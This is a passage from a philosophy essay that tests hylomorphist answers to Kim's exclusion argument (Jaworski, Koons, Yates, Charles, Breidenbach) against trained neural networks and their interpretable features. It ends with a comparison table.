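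The best case for the constraint view is that engineers design circuits to suppress noise. They leave a wide margin between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, so the random motion of individual electrons almost never changes a result. If those motions are undetermined, the circuit's design ensures an outcome that the individual electrons do not. But the circuit's layout is one of the physical circumstances that fix the chance of each outcome, so this is consistent with the indeterministic version of causal closure. It also doesn't specifically support the causal power of a network's features, because the circuit would suppress noise in the same way if it were running a spreadsheet.

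A defender of constraints could appeal instead to how the weights came about. Natural selection explains why many adults whose ancestors kept dairy animals still produce lactase, the enzyme that splits the sugar in milk. Similarly, at each step of training, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the model has a "spider" direction, this is probably because activity along it helped to reduce errors on text about spiders.

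But the shape and charges of lactase, not natural selection, explain how it splits the sugar in a glass of milk. A molecule made in a laboratory with the same structure would work equally well. Similarly, if someone typed in random weights that happened to match the trained ones exactly, "spider" would have the same effect on the answer. Training explains why the feature is there, but its present effect depends on the present weights.

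The history of training may still be *evidence* that a feature has effects. One could argue, by analogy with Jackson's evolutionary argument about thirst, that training would not have shaped a feature that never affected the output. There are exceptions, since training, like evolution, can leave by-products. Kim could also accept this argument and still say that the individual activations made all the difference to the error.

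In a living cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, so the constraints maintain one another. A network's weights do nothing to preserve the memory that holds them. But mutual maintenance explains how a cell's constraints last. An enzyme still splits sugar even if nothing will replace it, so a constraint can have effects without being maintained in this way.

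### Both legs of the zig-zag

Koons would presumably class a computer, like a statue, as an accidental unity. He grants that a sodium chloride molecule is a substance, at least when it is not part of a living thing, so a computer's not being alive can't be the whole reason. His theory sets two conditions, and a network has to meet both.

*Instrumentation* requires the whole to give its parts powers that serve the whole's natural ends. A transistor seems to get no such powers from a network, since it switches current in the same way whether the machine is answering a question about spiders or adding up a bill. Koons might reply that switching is relevant to what the network does. He says that the gravitational and electromagnetic powers of a person's particles are relevant to how her body functions, whereas a power to interact with passing neutrinos might have nothing to do with her life and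 so might not depend on her. But relevance is poor evidence that one power derives from another. If it were enough, the transistor's power to switch would derive from a different program each time the operating system changed programs.

The network is also hard to reconcile with Koons's "No Two Masters" principle, on which nothing can be wholly the instrument of two things unless one is subordinate to the other. Companies that run language models usually process many users' requests together, so a memory cell that stores one weight contributes to many unrelated conversations at once. If each conversation were a whole with its own form, the cell would be the instrument of many wholes, none subordinate to another. We could instead treat the network as the whole and the conversations as things it does, but the same problem could arise again if the hardware is also running other programs.

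Natural ends pose a further difficulty. Simpson thinks organisms differ from heaps of matter partly because they have goals that nobody intends, whereas a network is trained to reduce a measure of error, which is a goal that somebody did intend. One could argue that a trained network acquires goals its engineers never had in mind, but a hylomorphist would still have to show that these goals belonged to the network as a whole by nature, as growing belongs to an oak.

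*Sustenance* requires that the parts have kept the whole in existence by working together. A chip can last for years in a drawer without any such process. Running it tends to shorten its life, because the current gradually displaces atoms in the wiring. A muscle, by contrast, wastes away without use.

The running network is a better candidate than the chip. In the most common kind of working memory, stored charges leak away, so a controller has to read and rewrite them many times a second. A network whose weights are in this kind of memory persists only because parts of the machine keep working. But the controller refreshes the memory regardless of what the network computes. The woman's reaching for water helps to keep her alive, whereas working out how many legs a spider has does not help to keep the network's weights in place.

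If the woman had died an instant after reaching, her thirst would still have moved her arm. Koons can accept this, since *sustenance* concerns what kept the whole in existence up to now, not whether it will last. But one can still ask why the present effect of a state should depend on how its bearer survived until now. Koons is inclined to think that an organism could not exist for only an instant, so he would say that any living thing must have some such history. That may be true without showing that this history makes its states effective.

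His own theory suggests that it does not. He warns that *sustenance* by itself could leave the parts doing all the causal work, so he also requires *instrumentation*. The objector is therefore right that self-maintenance is not what answers Kim, but the answer still does not extend to the network, because the network also fails *instrumentation*.

The same test raises a difficulty for organisms. A neuron in a dish can keep working for a while, as can a heart outside the body, just as a transistor can switch on a test bench. Koons needs the neuron to depend on the woman at the moment she reaches. It is not enough that a body grows its own neurons and shapes their connections, while transistors come from a factory, because that difference concerns how the neuron got its powers in the past.

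### Whether an artifact could have structure

In *Hylomorphism and Part-Whole Realism*, Jaworski says that a composite thing exists if and only if an individual is engaged in forming the materials that compose it, a test that does not mention life. By this test, gluing the pieces of a broken flowerpot together would not by itself make them one individual.

In a blog post, *Hylomorphism and Emergence*, Jaworski uses emergent powers to decide which things count as composite objects. Tables have no such powers, but organisms can do things that only a unified whole could do. He takes this approach from Peter van Inwagen, who argues that living things are the only composite objects.

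A reader called Catherine expected many simpler structures to exist, and Jaworski replied that his theory fits two pictures. Either nothing had a structure before life began, or atoms or molecules may already have had structures and life was a later stage in a gradual process. He hoped the gradual picture was true, but only because he found it more pleasing. Asked for his own view, he withheld judgement even about water, saying he did not know enough about the science. So an artifact could be a structured individual if it had powers its materials could not explain, but Jaworski names no such artifact.

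A network seems a less promising candidate than water. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether hydrogen, oxygen and their electrons fully explain the powers of water, but the weights, the input and the arithmetic are enough to explain a network's output. Jaworski's example of a firecracker fits features well. The firecracker explodes, and three of its atoms fly off along certain paths. We can define a condition that any three objects meet if they follow those paths, but this does not create a fourth thing with effects of its own. A feature is likewise a condition that a set of activations meets to some degree, and its effects follow from the activations and the weights.

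Jaworski's respect for science might lead him to the opposite conclusion. He thinks that when biologists explain an organism by dividing it into functional parts, we have some reason to believe it really has those parts. Researchers divide language models into features for much the same reason, because they learn very little from a list of activations. Seager points out that geologists also explain a great deal by dividing the Earth into interacting plates. The Earth is presumably not a structured individual, but Seager finds it hard to say what principle excludes it.

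In the comments on *The Hylomorphic Mind (Part 2)*, a reader, JBR, suggested that where biologists draw the boundaries of things like genes depends partly on what they want to explain. Jaworski replied that if it is unclear whether there really are genes, it is equally unclear whether anything there has a structure in his sense. He hoped that further research would show where the real divisions in nature lie. This worry is more serious for a network's features, because Sutter and colleagues proved that researchers can match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs if there is no limit on the translation between them.

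Jaworski's reply to Kim applies more easily to a trained network than his theory of structure does. The "spider" feature could explain why the model answered "8" and not "6", while the exact activations explain why it gave "8" a probability of, say, 0.93 and not 0.92. These explanations don't compete, and neither requires the network to be a structured individual. But Yates thought a physicalist could accept this part of Jaworski's answer without believing in structure. His reply also doesn't show that a feature could be a *reason* for the answer, as thirst is a reason for drinking.

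### Looking for a single state and an agent

Charles relies on the premise that desire is one state whose mental and physical sides we cannot define separately. This does not obviously require life, but it does require a psychological state that involves its matter by definition. Researchers define a network's "spider" feature by a direction among activations, without mentioning silicon or voltage, which is why the same feature can occur on different chips. Even if the feature were a psychological state, it could be defined without its matter, which Charles denies of desire. He infers that desire involves the body from the premise that voluntary movement does, but a network's output, such as a probability for the word "8", does not involve any particular matter by definition.

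A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs down might come closer. We could hardly define its need to recharge without mentioning the battery, and the state causes a movement that involves matter by definition. However, something similar is true of the float in a cistern, which shuts off the water by rising with it. The float's position is a physical state, and we don't say that the cistern wants less water. To treat the robot differently, Charles would need some reason, beyond our calling the state a need, to think that its low battery has a psychological side.

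Extending substance causation to a trained network requires saying what the agent would be. Breidenbach's account of action is about animals, although her work with Sadasivan on quantum physics allows inanimate substances to be causes too. Candidates for the agent include a chip, the stored weights, and one run of the program. A large model may be spread over several chips, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. The weights stay the same through these changes, but many copies of them can be running at once. None of these is as clearly one continuing thing as the woman is.

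Even if we settled on one, we would know only what produced the answer, not whether the "spider" feature contributed anything beyond the activations.

### Too many wholes or too few

The accounts that extend most readily to trained networks also extend to much else. Yates's account covers water molecules, the constraint view applies to pipes, and Stump's definition seems to include scissors. This breadth is acceptable if we only want an answer to the exclusion argument. Kim's reasoning casts doubt on the causal power of erosion and digestion as well as thirst, so a good answer ought to cover ordinary mechanisms. But the breadth is a problem for anyone who hoped that form would explain what distinguishes a thinking animal from a machine.

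Granting forms too freely can also bring back the problem of too many causes from the baseball example. If every direction in a layer of activations had its own form and power, each output would have countless causes, since the directions overlap and there is no limit to how many we can choose. Yates can say that structures only condition powers that physics supplies, so they don't add sufficient causes. Koons can't say this because he thinks that forms bring powers with them, so he has to limit the number of forms.

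Hylomorphists may require organic unity for reasons unrelated to exclusion. We can test this by removing the requirement from a theory and seeing whether Kim's argument becomes any stronger. If *instrumentation* did not require a natural end, the parts would still derive some of their powers from the whole, which is all Koons needs to deny that the parts exclude the whole as a cause. Jaworski appeals to living activity mainly to explain how Socrates can remain one individual while his matter changes, which is a different problem from whether his thoughts cause anything.

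The condition is still not arbitrary. An organism keeps itself distinct from its surroundings whether or not anyone is interested in it, so biology offers a way of counting wholes that does not depend on what we want to explain. A feature's boundaries depend much more on the method researchers use to find it. But the biological criterion only helps to decide which wholes there are, and Koons's salt molecule suggests that non-living things can be wholes too. The criterion does not show how any whole makes a difference to what its parts do.

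| Answer | What carries the efficacy | Does it need organic unity? | What follows for a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaworski | Structure, which coordinates what the parts do | Not in principle, though organisms are his only firm examples | Probably no structure. A feature and the exact activations can still explain different things |
| Koons | The whole, which gives its parts some of their powers | Not life as such, but a natural unity with natural ends | A transistor's powers do not seem to come from the network, and the network's computing does not sustain the hardware |
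| Yates | Geometric structure, as a condition on powers that physics supplies | No | The computer qualifies. A feature does so only on a wider notion of structure |
| Constraint | Organisation that narrows down what physics leaves open | No, though it helps to explain why constraints last | The weights resemble constraints, but a digital chip seems to leave little open |
| Charles | One state that is both mental and physical | Not explicitly, but it needs a psychological state that involves its matter by definition | Features do not qualify, because researchers define them without mentioning matter |
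| Breidenbach | The substance as agent | For animal action, yes. For causation by substances in general, no | There is no clear agent, and finding one would not show what a feature contributes |
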